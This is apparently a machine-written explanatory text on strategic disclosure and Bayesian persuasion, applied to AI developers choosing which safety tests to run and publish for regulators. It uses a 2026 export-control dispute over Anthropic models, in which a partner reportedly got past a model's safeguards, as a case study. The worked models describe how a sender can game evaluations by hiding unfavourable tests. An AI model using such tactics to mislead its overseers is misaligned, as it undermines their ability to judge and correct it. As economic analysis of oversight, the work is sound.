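# Strategic Disclosure to Regulators, Legislators and Rivals

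## Senders, receivers and evidence

Strategic disclosure is the practice of influencing a decision by choosing which facts to find out and which to show, without stating anything false. A company chooses which tests to run on a product and which results to publish, and a regulator, a legislator or a customer then decides based on the published results. Economists have modelled the practice since the early 1980s with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what other people choose. Much of the recent work is called information design, which Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, describe as the analysis of how far providing information alone can influence the players in a game. Such influence does not depend on fooling anyone. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, notes that a school may improve its students' job prospects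 by issuing only coarse grades. This can work even when every employer knows exactly how the grades were set. For Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, the central puzzle is why a receiver would listen to someone she knows is trying to change her mind.

A dispute in the summer of 2026 involved a regulator, an AI developer and a competitor. On June 12 the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, AI models that the American company Anthropic had launched days before. The Commerce Department was worried about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a trusted government partner, identified by CNN as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. The order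 barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the Commerce Secretary said that his office had worked with the company to "analyse and approve" Fable 5. Neither side described the technical changes behind the reversal. Meanwhile OpenAI, a competitor, was limiting the first release of its new model to a small group of partners at the government's request.

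A developer held test results, officials had to decide whether its product could be released, and a rival was watching both. The officials' decision can only loosely be called approval, because the United States has no standing procedure for approving AI models as it does for drugs. In August the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

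### The approval game

The *sender* holds or produces information and wants to influence a decision. The *receiver* sees what the sender discloses and makes the decision. In the Fable dispute, Anthropic was a sender and the Commerce Department was a receiver. If CNN's report was correct, Amazon was a second sender, which Anthropic did not control. The *state* is the fact the receiver wants to know, such as whether the model is safe. Her *prior* is the probability she gives to that state before the disclosure, and her *posterior* is the probability she gives it afterwards.

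A small game can illustrate most of the theory. A developer has built a model that is either safe or unsafe, and a regulator either approves it or refuses. The developer gains 1 from approval and 0 from refusal, whether or not the model is safe. The regulator gains 1 from a correct decision and 0 from a mistake. Both start with a prior of 0.3 that the model is safe. The numbers come from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), in which a prosecutor always wants a conviction and a judge wants to convict only the guilty.

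With these payoffs, the regulator approves the model if she thinks the probability that it is safe is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and by convention she approves.) At her prior of 0.3 she refuses, so a developer that cannot change her belief gets nothing.

The threshold of 0.5 describes a regulator who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) has a more general version. Suppose the regulator's loss is q if she approves an unsafe model and 1 − q if she refuses a safe one. If she thinks the model is safe with probability p, her expected loss is (1 − p)q from approval and p(1 − q) from refusal, so approval is better exactly when p is greater than q. A regulator who thinks a wrongful approval is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal has a threshold of 0.9. The 0.5 threshold keeps the arithmetic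 simple, but 0.9 may well be more realistic for a product that might help someone build a weapon.

Bayes' rule is the formula that takes a prior to a posterior. Suppose there is a test that a safe model passes nine times in ten and an unsafe model passes two times in ten. After a pass, the regulator divides the probability of "safe and passes" by the probability of a pass of any kind:

Pr(safe | pass) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

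After a fail, the same calculation gives 0.03 / 0.59, or about 0.05. Before the test, the regulator expects a pass with probability 0.41 and a fail with probability 0.59. Weighting the two posteriors by these probabilities gives 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.3, which is her prior. This holds for any test and any message. Little explains that if she expected to be more confident on average after hearing from the developer, she ought to raise her prior now. A sender therefore cannot raise a rational receiver's belief on average, but he may still be able to change how often she acts as he wishes, which is what most of the theory means by persuasion.

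The calculation assumed that the regulator knows how likely each result is in each state. She does if the result comes from a test of known accuracy. If the developer writes a statement or summary, those likelihoods depend on the developer's *strategy*, meaning what it would send if the model were safe and what it would send if the model were unsafe. A reassuring summary is weak evidence of safety if developers of unsafe models write reassuring summaries too. The developer's best strategy depends in turn on how the regulator interprets what it sends.

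An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that fit together. The usual version, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, has three conditions. The sender's message is the best one for him in each state, given how the receiver will respond. The receiver's action is the best one for her, given her beliefs. Her beliefs follow from the sender's actual strategy by Bayes' rule, wherever the rule applies. If every developer is expected to publish its results, the rule doesn't apply to silence, because silence has a probability of zero and the regulator would have to divide zero by zero. The modeller then has to assume what she would believe after silence, and a conclusion about what silence means can depend on that assumption.

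### Four questions that separate the models

Theorists have written down a great many disclosure games. Most of the differences between them come down to four questions about the situation.

Commitment is the sender's ability to bind itself in advance to a test and to reporting whatever it shows. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor is free to choose whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. Economists call the study of such situations Bayesian persuasion. AI developers are rarely so constrained. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, describes a possible exit clause under which a developer that had committed to a test could still block publication of the findings, though it would have to disclose the purpose and dates of the engagement.

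Commitment can also be partial. Fréchette and colleagues model this with a game in which the sender publicly announces a plan for what to report, learns the state, and then may secretly revise the plan. The message comes from the announced plan with probability ρ and otherwise from the revised one, so ρ measures commitment on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Real developers presumably fall somewhere in between.

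The models also differ in what the sender knows at the start. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor knows no more than the judge when he chooses his investigation. In most models without commitment, the sender already knows the state when he speaks. A developer commissioning an evaluation probably falls between these cases, because it has watched the model throughout training. If so, the regulator may learn something even from the developer's choice of test.

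Messages differ in whether the receiver can check them. Fréchette and colleagues give their sender three messages, which in the approval game would be "safe", "unsafe" and a blank. When information is unverifiable, the developer can send any of the three, whether or not the model is safe. When it is verifiable, the developer can send only the true label or the blank. Costless claims that nobody can check are called cheap talk. Verifiable disclosure relies on evidence that a sender can withhold but cannot fake. The best-known argument about it is unraveling, in which receivers read silence as the worst news, so senders end up disclosing everything. One document can contain both kinds of message, such as a benchmark score that outsiders can reproduce and a statement about internal testing that they have to take on trust.

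A receiver may not know how much evidence the sender holds. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) gives the example of a company offering shares to investors. Its officers present an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast reviewed by the company's bankers, and an impressive demonstration of its technology. Even if each item is sound, the investor doesn't know what else the officers could have presented. They may be showing less evidence than they could, which is *concealment*. Or they may have had room for only three items and chosen the best three out of thirty, which is *selection*.

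The approval game shows how much this can matter. Suppose the developer runs ten different versions of the test from above and shows the regulator a single pass. An unsafe model passes any one version with probability 0.2, so if the versions are independent, it passes at least one with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. A safe model is almost certain to pass at least one. Although the pass is genuine, it should raise the regulator's probability that the model is safe only from 0.3 to about 0.32. A pass would have raised it to 0.66 if the developer had run the test only once.

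*Skepticism* here means that the receiver corrects for omissions. Given the same passing result, a regulator who takes it at face value approves the model, while one who knows about the ten versions and allows for them refuses it. General wariness is not enough, because the right correction depends on how many versions the developer ran, which the regulator may not know. If the developer ran two versions and showed a pass, her posterior should be about 0.54 and she should approve the model, but if it ran three, her posterior should be about 0.47 and she should refuse.

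Selective disclosure can benefit receivers as well as senders. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) shows this for firms and political campaigns that use personal data to decide what to tell each consumer or voter. The result depends partly on whether the receivers are wary of the data collection.

### What AI developers test and publish

A *capability evaluation* is a test of what an AI model can do, including dangerous tasks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the main body that runs such tests for the US government. It looks for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Developers take part voluntarily. They frequently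 give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, as News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports, because a model that refuses to write an attack on a computer system may still be able to write one. Evaluations can also be used in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) suggests that such safety cases might become relevant to regulation in the near future.

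A *model report*, often called a system card or model card, is a developer's own document on a model's tests and safeguards. Since the developer writes it, all four questions apply. According to *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), an experimental paper on AI markets, suppliers of AI systems can highlight favourable benchmarks and under-report limitations and safety risks. They can curate a voluntary model card for the same purpose.

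Outsiders are not well placed to fill the gaps. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most of the researchers capable of evaluating the leading systems work for the companies that build them. She contrasts this with medicine, where drug companies have to run their trials under a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration. Her article is an opinion piece, and CAISI's 40 assessments show that the government has some information. But the developer usually knows more about its model than anyone who has to make a decision about it.

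A model report has several receivers, unlike the approval game, which has one. Customers pay for ability. Regulators worry about some of the same abilities, and rivals may learn from the report what is possible and roughly how far behind they are. (Economists call the loss a sender suffers when rivals learn from its disclosures a *proprietary cost*.) A developer would therefore like to look strong to its customers and harmless to its regulators. It can do both by reporting high scores on office work and low scores on weapons, but not with a skill like finding software flaws, which helps people attack networks as well as defend them.

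In the spring of 2026, Anthropic described its Mythos model as far ahead of others in cybersecurity, and within about a month governments, banks and utility companies were alarmed, News Ghana reports. By early May the Trump administration was reportedly considering a mandatory review of models before release, and Tom's Hardware names Mythos as the catalyst. By then Anthropic had decided to withhold the model because of the risk. An outsider could take the company's statements as a warning, as advertising or as some of each, and could not tell which from the statements alone.

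### What different kinds of evidence can show

That difficulty over motive affects the whole subject, and it is one reason why no single kind of evidence is enough. Theoretical models show which disclosures follow from assumptions about what the sender wants and how the receiver reasons. But real people may not reason that way, and a model can be elegant without describing much. Little makes this criticism of models with commitment, which have spread quickly through political science and economics. He considers their insights mainly technical and poorly suited to explaining most of what researchers have found about campaigns, partisan media and lobbying.

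Laboratory experiments can test whether receivers draw the right conclusion from a blank message, because the experimenter sets the rules and knows what the sender knew. Fréchette and colleagues could change ρ, or whether messages were verifiable, while keeping the rest of their game the same. They point out that a sender's degree of commitment is often difficult to measure outside the laboratory. But volunteers playing a short game for modest sums are quite different from a government department with lawyers and technical staff.

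Field data come from senders with something real at stake. Researchers studying nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades, for instance, found that sellers disclosed less than the unraveling argument predicts. Such data record sellers' behaviour but not their motives. A restaurant may post no grade because the grade is bad, because the owner thinks customers don't care, or because nobody has got round to it.

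Case studies can show a mechanism at work from beginning to end. The Fable dispute proves that a third party's finding can lead to a model being taken off the market within days of its launch, over the developer's objections. It does not show how often this happens, because newspapers report a suspension that cuts off users worldwide but usually not an unfavourable evaluation that a developer quietly files away.

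## Theory of tests announced in advance

In the approval game, the regulator refuses the model at her prior of 0.3 and the developer gets nothing. Now suppose the developer can announce a test before anyone knows how the model will do on it, and cannot hide or alter the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow solved this case in 2011. They also proved that no form of communication with weaker commitment would gain the developer more, so their solution is an upper limit on what a developer can achieve by informing a rational regulator.

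### Finding the best test

In this game, a test is defined by the probability that a safe model passes and the probability that an unsafe one passes. Two results, pass and fail, are enough because the regulator has only two actions. The developer picks the test, and the regulator sees which one it picked before the result comes in. Kamenica describes the regulator's behaviour from then on as mechanical. The regulator knows both probabilities, so she applies Bayes' rule and takes the better action.

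Comparing all possible tests one by one would be awkward, because changing the test alters both how often the model passes and what the regulator concludes from a pass. Kamenica and Gentzkow instead choose the regulator's posteriors directly, and show that the only restriction is that they average to her prior, which is 0.3 here. The developer can therefore design a test that produces posteriors of 0.2 and 0.4 with equal probability, or 0 and 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, but not 0.5 and 0.6, since both are above 0.3.

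The developer's payoff, as a function of the regulator's posterior, is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. A test that leads to two posteriors gives the developer a weighted average of the payoffs at those two points, which lies on the straight line between them. The developer's best average payoff at each prior is the height of the *concave closure* of the payoff function, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below it. Here the concave closure rises in a straight line from 0 at a posterior of 0 to 1 at a posterior of 0.5, and then stays flat. At the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, so the developer can get approval 60 percent of the time.

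The string touches the graph at 0 and at 0.5, and these are the posteriors that the best test produces. The posterior 0.5 has to come up with probability 0.6, because 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Running Bayes' rule backwards gives the test itself:

Pr(pass | safe) = (0.5 × 0.6) / 0.3 = 1

Pr(pass | unsafe) = (0.5 × 0.6) / 0.7 = 3/7

Of 100 models, 30 are safe, and all 30 pass the test. Of the 70 unsafe models, 30 also pass. The regulator approves the 60 that pass, knowing that half of them are unsafe and that the developer designed the test to get as many approvals as possible. Approving them isn't a mistake, because the odds are even. But the test doesn't help her, since she makes the right decision about 70 of the 100 models, the same number as if she had refused them all without a test.

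The more ordinary test from the introduction would get the developer approval only 41 percent of the time. It fails some safe models, and a pass raises the regulator's belief that the model is safe further than approval requires. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the best test for the sender generally avoids both problems. When the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, she is certain that it is the right one. When she takes an action the sender likes more, she is indifferent between two actions, apart from some special cases. A developer that wanted to persuade would therefore choose an evaluation that passes every safe model and many unsafe ones.

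The solution assumes that an indifferent regulator approves. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) finds that the sender's payoff typically doesn't depend on such an assumption. In the approval game, the developer could pass 42 percent of unsafe models rather than 42.9 percent. After a pass, the regulator would then put the probability that the model is safe at about 0.505 and strictly prefer to approve it, while the approval rate would drop only from 0.6 to 0.594.

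The method is older than the theory of persuasion. Kamenica traces it to a group of game theorists, including Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who worked for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1966 to 1968. They worried, among other things, that the Russians might learn something about the American arsenal from the American negotiating strategy. Their mathematics was used only in the study of repeated games for decades, until economists wrote down a model in which someone chooses what information others receive.

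### A stricter or better-informed regulator

The same method works for any approval bar q above the prior of 0.3. The best test passes every safe model and a share 0.3(1 − q)/(0.7q) of the unsafe ones, so the approval rate is 0.3/q. With the stricter bar of 0.9 from the introduction, the test can pass only about 4.8 percent of unsafe models, and the approval rate falls to one third. Of every 100 models tested, about 3 are unsafe and approved, compared with 30 under the less strict bar.

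So a stricter regulator gets a more informative test. By her own standard she still gains nothing, since a pass again leaves her indifferent. But others may gain a great deal. A legislator who considers both mistakes equally bad would see about 97 right decisions in 100 under the strict regulator, but only 70 under a regulator who shared his view.

The receiver also benefits from having her own information. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, rework the example with a bank regulator as sender and a depositor as receiver. The bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. A depositor who leaves his money in gains y if the bank is solvent and loses 1 if it isn't, and y is less than 1. To prevent a run, the regulator designs a stress test that flags insolvent banks as rarely as possible. If y is 0.9, she has to flag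 only 10 percent of them. Suppose the depositor also has his own source that is right 70 percent of the time, and the regulator knows what he learned from it. By their formula, he will then pull out of at least 43 percent of insolvent banks. That minimum rises to about 67 percent if his source is right 82.5 percent of the time.

The approval game should work the same way. The developer's best test leaves the regulator indifferent between approving and refusing, so even weak evidence from elsewhere can lead her to refuse. A developer that expects her to have such evidence has to offer a test that will still convince her despite it.

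### When persuasion gains nothing

If the regulator's prior is already at or above her bar, she approves by default and a test can only hurt the developer. More generally, Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender can't gain from persuasion unless there is some information he would want to share if he had it. If there is such information, and the receiver strictly prefers her default action to every other, then some test benefits him. The strict preference matters because bad news can then leave her action unchanged. For example, a regulator who already refuses when her belief is 0.3 would still refuse if it fell to 0.1.

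That stops being true when the receiver's action responds smoothly to her beliefs. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* describes a politician who wants a bureaucrat to put effort into a policy. The bureaucrat's effort rises with his estimate of how well the policy works, but by less and less. Good news therefore adds less effort than equally large bad news takes away, so if the two start with the same prior, no experiment helps the politician. The payoff is already concave, so the string leaves no gap to exploit. If the payoff is convex instead, the sender does best by disclosing everything.

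In Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example, a lobbyist can commission a study to influence a politician, who wants to set a policy at its socially best level. The lobbyist wants a weighted average of that level and a fixed target that is higher than any level that could be best. His best choice is a study that reveals everything if he puts more than half the weight on the socially best level, and no study if he puts less than half on it. How extreme the target is doesn't affect this choice, because it changes his expected payoff by the same amount whichever study he chooses.

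Real industries fund slanted studies, but this model gives them no reason to. As possible explanations, Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that the lobbyists may be unable to commit to leaving the results alone, or that their payoffs may differ from those in the example. I would add a caution that the model relies heavily on the lobbyists and their audience starting with the same prior.

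Developers and regulators often disagree from the outset about how dangerous a model is. Kamenica reports Alonso and Câmara's finding that when a sender and receiver start with different beliefs, the sender can almost always gain from some test, provided the receiver's action depends only on her average estimate. This holds even if her initial belief is mistaken in the sender's favour.

### Several receivers

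Most disclosures reach more than one decision-maker. Bergemann and Morris compare information design with mechanism design, the study of how to write the rules of an auction or a vote. A mechanism designer chooses the rules and takes what the players know as given, whereas an information designer decides what the players know under rules that are already fixed. The information designer can think of each message as a recommended action, subject to a constraint called obedience, which requires that every player find it worthwhile to follow the recommendation, given what it tells her.

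A designer who faces several players also has to choose between public and private messages. Bergemann and Morris find that public messages suit a designer who wants the players to act alike, and private ones suit a designer who wants their actions to be unrelated. Competing firms, for example, would all like to know how strong demand is, but each would rather expand when the others don't. They do best jointly when each sees its own noisy estimate. Voting bodies raise further problems, which belong with the theory of informing legislators.

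Publishing a model report, so that all regulators see the same evidence, can help a lenient regulator. Suppose two regulators have bars of 0.5 and 0.9, and the developer gains 1 from each approval. The developer's best public test is the one designed for the strict regulator. It produces a posterior of either 0.9, at which both regulators approve, or 0, at which neither does. The developer's expected gain is two thirds, compared with about 0.93 from separate confidential reports. The lenient regulator approves a third of the time rather than 60 percent, and makes far fewer mistakes. This benefit disappears if the lenient regulator's approval is worth more than 1.25 times the strict one's, because the developer then designs the public test for the lenient regulator.

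### Secret tests after the announced one

All of this assumes commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption with cases in which something outside the model enforces it. Major medical journals, for instance, consider a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. They also show that the sender needs less commitment than it seems. If he chooses the test publicly, sees the result privately, and can withhold the result but not fake it, the possible outcomes are the same as before, because the receiver knows that a result exists and can infer that a withheld one is unfavorable to him.

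Announcing tests in advance can be less effective when the receiver doesn't know which tests exist. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to a first test, whose result everyone sees. He can then run more tests in private, choosing each one after seeing the previous result, and show only the results he likes. The receiver learns of an extra test only if he shows her its result. Only the sender knows the maximum number of extra tests he can run. The paper uses the example of a drug company, which may run unregistered trials once its drug is on the market.

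In their main illustration, the receiver has three actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. For an AI model, these might be refusal, release to a small group of partners, and general release. The regulator refuses if her probability that the model is safe is below 1/3, allows release to partners if it is from 1/3 to 2/3, and allows general release if it is higher. The string rises in a straight line from 0 at probability 0 to 2 at probability 1/3, so its height at a prior of 0.3 is 1.8. This is the developer's *commitment payoff*, the most it can get with full commitment. The best test passes every safe model and 6/7 of the unsafe ones. The model passes with probability 0.9, and a pass raises the regulator's probability that it is safe to exactly 1/3. A fail proves that it is unsafe. A developer that revealed everything would get 3 with probability 0.3, or 0.9 on average.

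After the model passes the first test, the regulator is about to allow a limited release. The developer secretly runs a second test that shows conclusively whether the model is safe. If the model is safe, the developer discloses the result and gets general release. If it is unsafe, the developer says nothing and hopes to keep the limited release. If the regulator still drew no inference from silence, the developer's average payoff would rise to 0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.1.

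She won't, if she is rational. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the developer could run such a test. Half of the safe models that passed would then have come with proof, so after a pass and no proof her probability of safety is

(1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3) = 0.2

and she refuses. The announced test was good enough only as long as she believed that there was nothing else to see.

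Kamenica and Gentzkow argued that a sender who uses the best test never wants to test further. Their argument still holds when the sender must report any further test in full, and fails only when he can hide bad results. At the posterior 1/3, for example, a conclusive second test that must be reported would give the developer a payoff of 3 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. Without the second test, the developer would get 2.

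Dai and colleagues call a belief *non-credible* if the receiver still considers some state possible that the sender would gain by proving. In the example, these are the beliefs strictly between 0 and 2/3. At 0 the sender has nothing favourable left to prove, and from 2/3 upwards the receiver already takes the sender's preferred action. For games in which the states and actions have a natural order from low to high, they prove that if the best test never leads to a non-credible belief, the sender can get his commitment payoff in some equilibrium, whatever the receiver believes about the number of extra tests. If the best test does lead to such a belief, then for some beliefs about that number the sender gets less than his commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

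The simple approval game passes this check. Its best test leads to posteriors of 0 and 0.5, and the developer already has approval at 0.5, so it gains nothing from a secret test and the 0.6 approval rate can still hold. A regulator with only two options is therefore less of a problem for a developer trying to persuade it than one that can also grant partial access.

### Why the number of tests matters

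Suppose the regulator knows that the developer can run exactly three extra tests. The developer can run three that are as uninformative as a coin toss and publish all the results. This proves that the developer has hidden nothing, and Dai and colleagues show that the developer gets its commitment payoff in every equilibrium. If the regulator doesn't know how many extra tests the developer can run, the developer could publish three results and still be hiding a fourth.

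The proof compares developers with different numbers of tests. Suppose the three-action example had an equilibrium worth 1.8. A safe model would then always end up with limited release. A developer with one extra test could copy what the other developer does, add a conclusive test at the end, and show the result only if it is good. This would earn it at least 0.3 more, because the model is safe with probability 0.3 and the gain is then 1. A developer with yet another test could do the same again. Payoffs can't go above 3, so the supposed equilibrium breaks down if the regulator thinks many different numbers of tests are plausible. When the prior is below 1/3, it breaks down even if the regulator only thinks the developer is equally likely to have no extra test or one.

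A little uncertainty about how many tests the sender has is sometimes harmless. If the receiver is nearly sure of the number, there is an equilibrium in which the sender gets close to his commitment payoff. Dai and colleagues also construct a case with four actions, worth 0, 2, 3 and 3.5, in which he gets the full commitment payoff although she doesn't know whether he has one extra test or none. The announced test is uninformative, and a sender who has the extra test uses that to persuade her. If the result is bad, he stays silent, and she can't tell him from a sender who had no extra test.

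The result also depends on how strictly one defines an equilibrium. Dai and colleagues require that a receiver who sees proof of a state must believe it, even if she never expected to see any. They contrast this with independent work by Arieli and Stewart (2025), who use a weaker definition and find that the sender can keep his commitment payoff in a broad class of cases. The stricter requirement seems more reasonable for a regulator with technical staff. Making extra tests slightly costly doesn't change the main conclusions.

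The regulator may benefit from what hurts the developer here. The test that was worth 1.8 to the developer gave her nothing. If she can't rule out any number of extra tests, there is an equilibrium in which the developer reveals the state at the outset, because she treats anything less than full proof as the worst news consistent with the evidence. The developer then gets 0.9, and she makes no mistakes. But other equilibria may also exist, and the theory doesn't determine which one people would settle on. AI developers test their models throughout training, and outsiders have little idea how often, so the model's uncertainty about the number of tests is probably realistic for them.

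### Reputation and partly reliable reports

The prospect of dealing with regulators again might keep a developer honest even if it can't bind itself. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, study a long-lived sender who makes unverifiable claims to a series of short-lived receivers. They find that a patient sender can match his commitment payoff on average only if later receivers can monitor his record perfectly and the best test is partitional, meaning that it sorts states into groups without randomizing.

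The best test in the approval game passes some unsafe models and fails others at random, so it isn't partitional. A developer with an unsafe model would have to report a fail four times in seven, even though reporting a pass would get the model approved. It will do so only if a false pass would lose it as much in future trust as the approval is worth. But the developer then loses that trust whenever an unsafe model passes, including the three times in seven that the test allows, and this cancels the gain. Its average payoff is 0.3, the same as it would get by reporting honestly.

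*Persuasion for the long run*, the version of the paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*, finds that reputation can support even the full-commitment outcome without costly punishments if the public record contains only coarse summary statistics, as online ratings often do. A summary presumably works because it shows whether the overall rate of false passes is right without exposing each one. A vaguer record can therefore make a sender more persuasive, which a regulator might not want. Either kind of record also takes time to build, and a leading AI developer releases only a few models a year. Outsiders may never find out whether an approved model was dangerous.

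Repeated contact can also occur within a single negotiation. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2023) models persuasion in which information arrives gradually, at a cost to both sides, and neither side can commit to its next move. Persuasion may fail completely, but if the costs are small enough, the equilibrium outcome can be almost anything from close to Kamenica and Gentzkow's solution to full revelation.

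The other substitute for commitment is an institution that the sender can influence only some of the time. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models a sender who commissions a study and can influence the report with some probability. An evaluation team whose managers sometimes overrule it would be an example. Call the probability that the report is free from influence x. In the approval game, a developer that can influence the report will always turn it into a pass, so the official test has to be stricter to compensate. With x at 0.8, the official test can pass only 2/7 of unsafe models, and influence brings the total back to 3/7. The regulator still approves 60 percent of the time. When x falls to 4/7, the official test has to be perfectly accurate to maintain that rate. Just below 4/7, a pass no longer convinces the regulator, and the approval rate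 drops from 60 percent to zero.

Lipnowski and colleagues prove that such sudden drops can occur and that the receiver can be better off when the sender has more influence. The three-action example illustrates the second possibility if the prior is 0.5 instead of 0.3. With full commitment, the developer's best test leaves the regulator's belief at either 1/3 or 2/3. She is indifferent between two actions at each of these beliefs, so she gains nothing from the test. When x is 0.6, the developer's best official test needs a third result, which occurs 10 percent of the time and identifies some unsafe models with certainty. The developer's payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.4, and the regulator can refuse some models that she would otherwise have allowed.

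It also matters which reports are open to influence. In a 2019 draft of the same paper, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin let the probability of influence depend on the state, and find that a sender who addresses the public especially wants his report to be protected from influence when the state is bad. The same is true in the approval game, because a safe model passes the best test even without influence, while every unsafe model that might have passed because of influence makes a pass less convincing.

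## Theory of claims that cannot be checked

A developer with no test to announce and no evidence to show can still tell the regulator that its model is safe. Such a claim is cheap talk, and it has no effect in the approval game. Suppose the regulator approved every model whose developer said "safe" and refused the rest. All 100 developers would then say "safe", including the 70 with unsafe models. Her belief that any given model is safe would stay at 0.3, so she would do better to refuse them all. The approval rate therefore stays at zero, compared with 60 percent under the best test announced in advance.

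The same goes for any sender who wants the receiver's action to be as high as possible, whatever the truth. Smith proves this in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9 Cheap Talk* for a company that always wants a higher share price. If two of its messages led to different prices, the company would never send the one that led to the lower price. A sender can still reveal information that doesn't change the receiver's action. For example, a developer loses nothing by admitting that its model is unsafe if the regulator will refuse approval either way.

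### When the two sides partly agree

Claims that cannot be checked can affect the regulator's decision if the developer doesn't always want wider access. The standard model is in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its most common version, the state t is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Here, t is the share of the public that could safely have access to an AI model. The regulator chooses the share a that gets access, and her loss is (a − t)², so she wants a to equal t. The developer's loss is (a − t − b)², so it wants a to exceed t by b, its bias. It doesn't want a to be any higher than that, perhaps because an accident would hurt the developer too.

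The developer can't credibly give an exact figure. If the regulator took figures at face value, a developer with a bias of 0.1 and a state of 0.5 would claim 0.6. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the state. (Parts of their proof were wrong, but the theorem is correct, according to Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, who repaired it.)

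Call the ends of the intervals t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_N = 1. When the regulator hears that the state is in interval i, she chooses its midpoint, aᵢ = (tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2. A developer whose state is exactly tᵢ must be indifferent between reporting the interval below and the one above. Otherwise, developers just to one side of tᵢ would switch. Its ideal share therefore lies halfway between the two actions:

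tᵢ + b = (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2

Substituting the midpoints and rearranging gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

So each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the first has length L, the N lengths add up to NL + 2N(N−1)b. They have to add up to 1, so

L = (1 − 2N(N−1)b) / N

L is positive only if 2N(N−1)b is below 1, which limits N, the number of different messages the developer can send. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) is a benchmark that uses this game to test the honesty of language models. It uses the limit to detect advisers that reveal more than any such equilibrium allows.

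With b at 0.1, the expression is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so the developer has at most two messages. The first interval runs from 0 to 0.3 and the second from 0.3 to 1, and the regulator responds with 0.15 or 0.65 respectively. A developer at the cut-off would like 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, calculate the regulator's expected loss as 37/1200, or about 0.031. Without any information it would be 1/12, or about 0.083, so even this crude message removes more than half of her expected loss.

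The cut-off between two messages is ½ − 2b, where b is the developer's bias. It reaches zero when b is 1/4, and at that bias or above the developer can convey nothing. With a bias of 0.01, it can send seven different messages. The lowest interval is then about 0.02 long and the highest about 0.26, so the developer is much more precise about bad news than about good news.

The bias doesn't help the developer, because the regulator allows for it and chooses an average share of 0.5 whatever b is. The developer's expected loss is the regulator's plus b², or about 0.041 when b is 0.1. If the developer could bind itself to report the exact state, its loss would be only 0.01. There is also always an equilibrium, which economists call babbling, in which the regulator ignores everything the developer says and the developer has no reason to say anything useful. Crawford and Sobel show that, before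 the developer learns the state, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, but that doesn't guarantee they will reach it.

A yes-or-no approval can work in a similar way if the developer would rather not release its worst models. In an example adapted from Smith, safety is a number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and the regulator approves a model if she expects its safety to be at least 0.5. The developer wants approval only for models above 0.3, and calls only those "safe." Their average safety is 0.65, so she approves them. She therefore approves 70 percent of models, but would approve only 50 percent if she could observe safety herself. If she instead required an expected safety of 0.9, she would approve the models the developer calls safe only if the developer itself wanted to hold back every model below 0.8.

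An unreliable channel can make talk more informative. Blume and colleagues keep b at 0.1 but replace one message in 126, on average, with a random one. The developer can now use three intervals, with cut-offs at 0.04 and 0.32, and the regulator's expected loss falls slightly, to 36/1200. When the regulator hears the lowest message, she allows for the chance that it is an error and chooses 0.1 instead of 0.02. That is closer to what a developer with a very low state wants, so such a developer is willing to reveal that its state is low.

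### When the sender's motives are known

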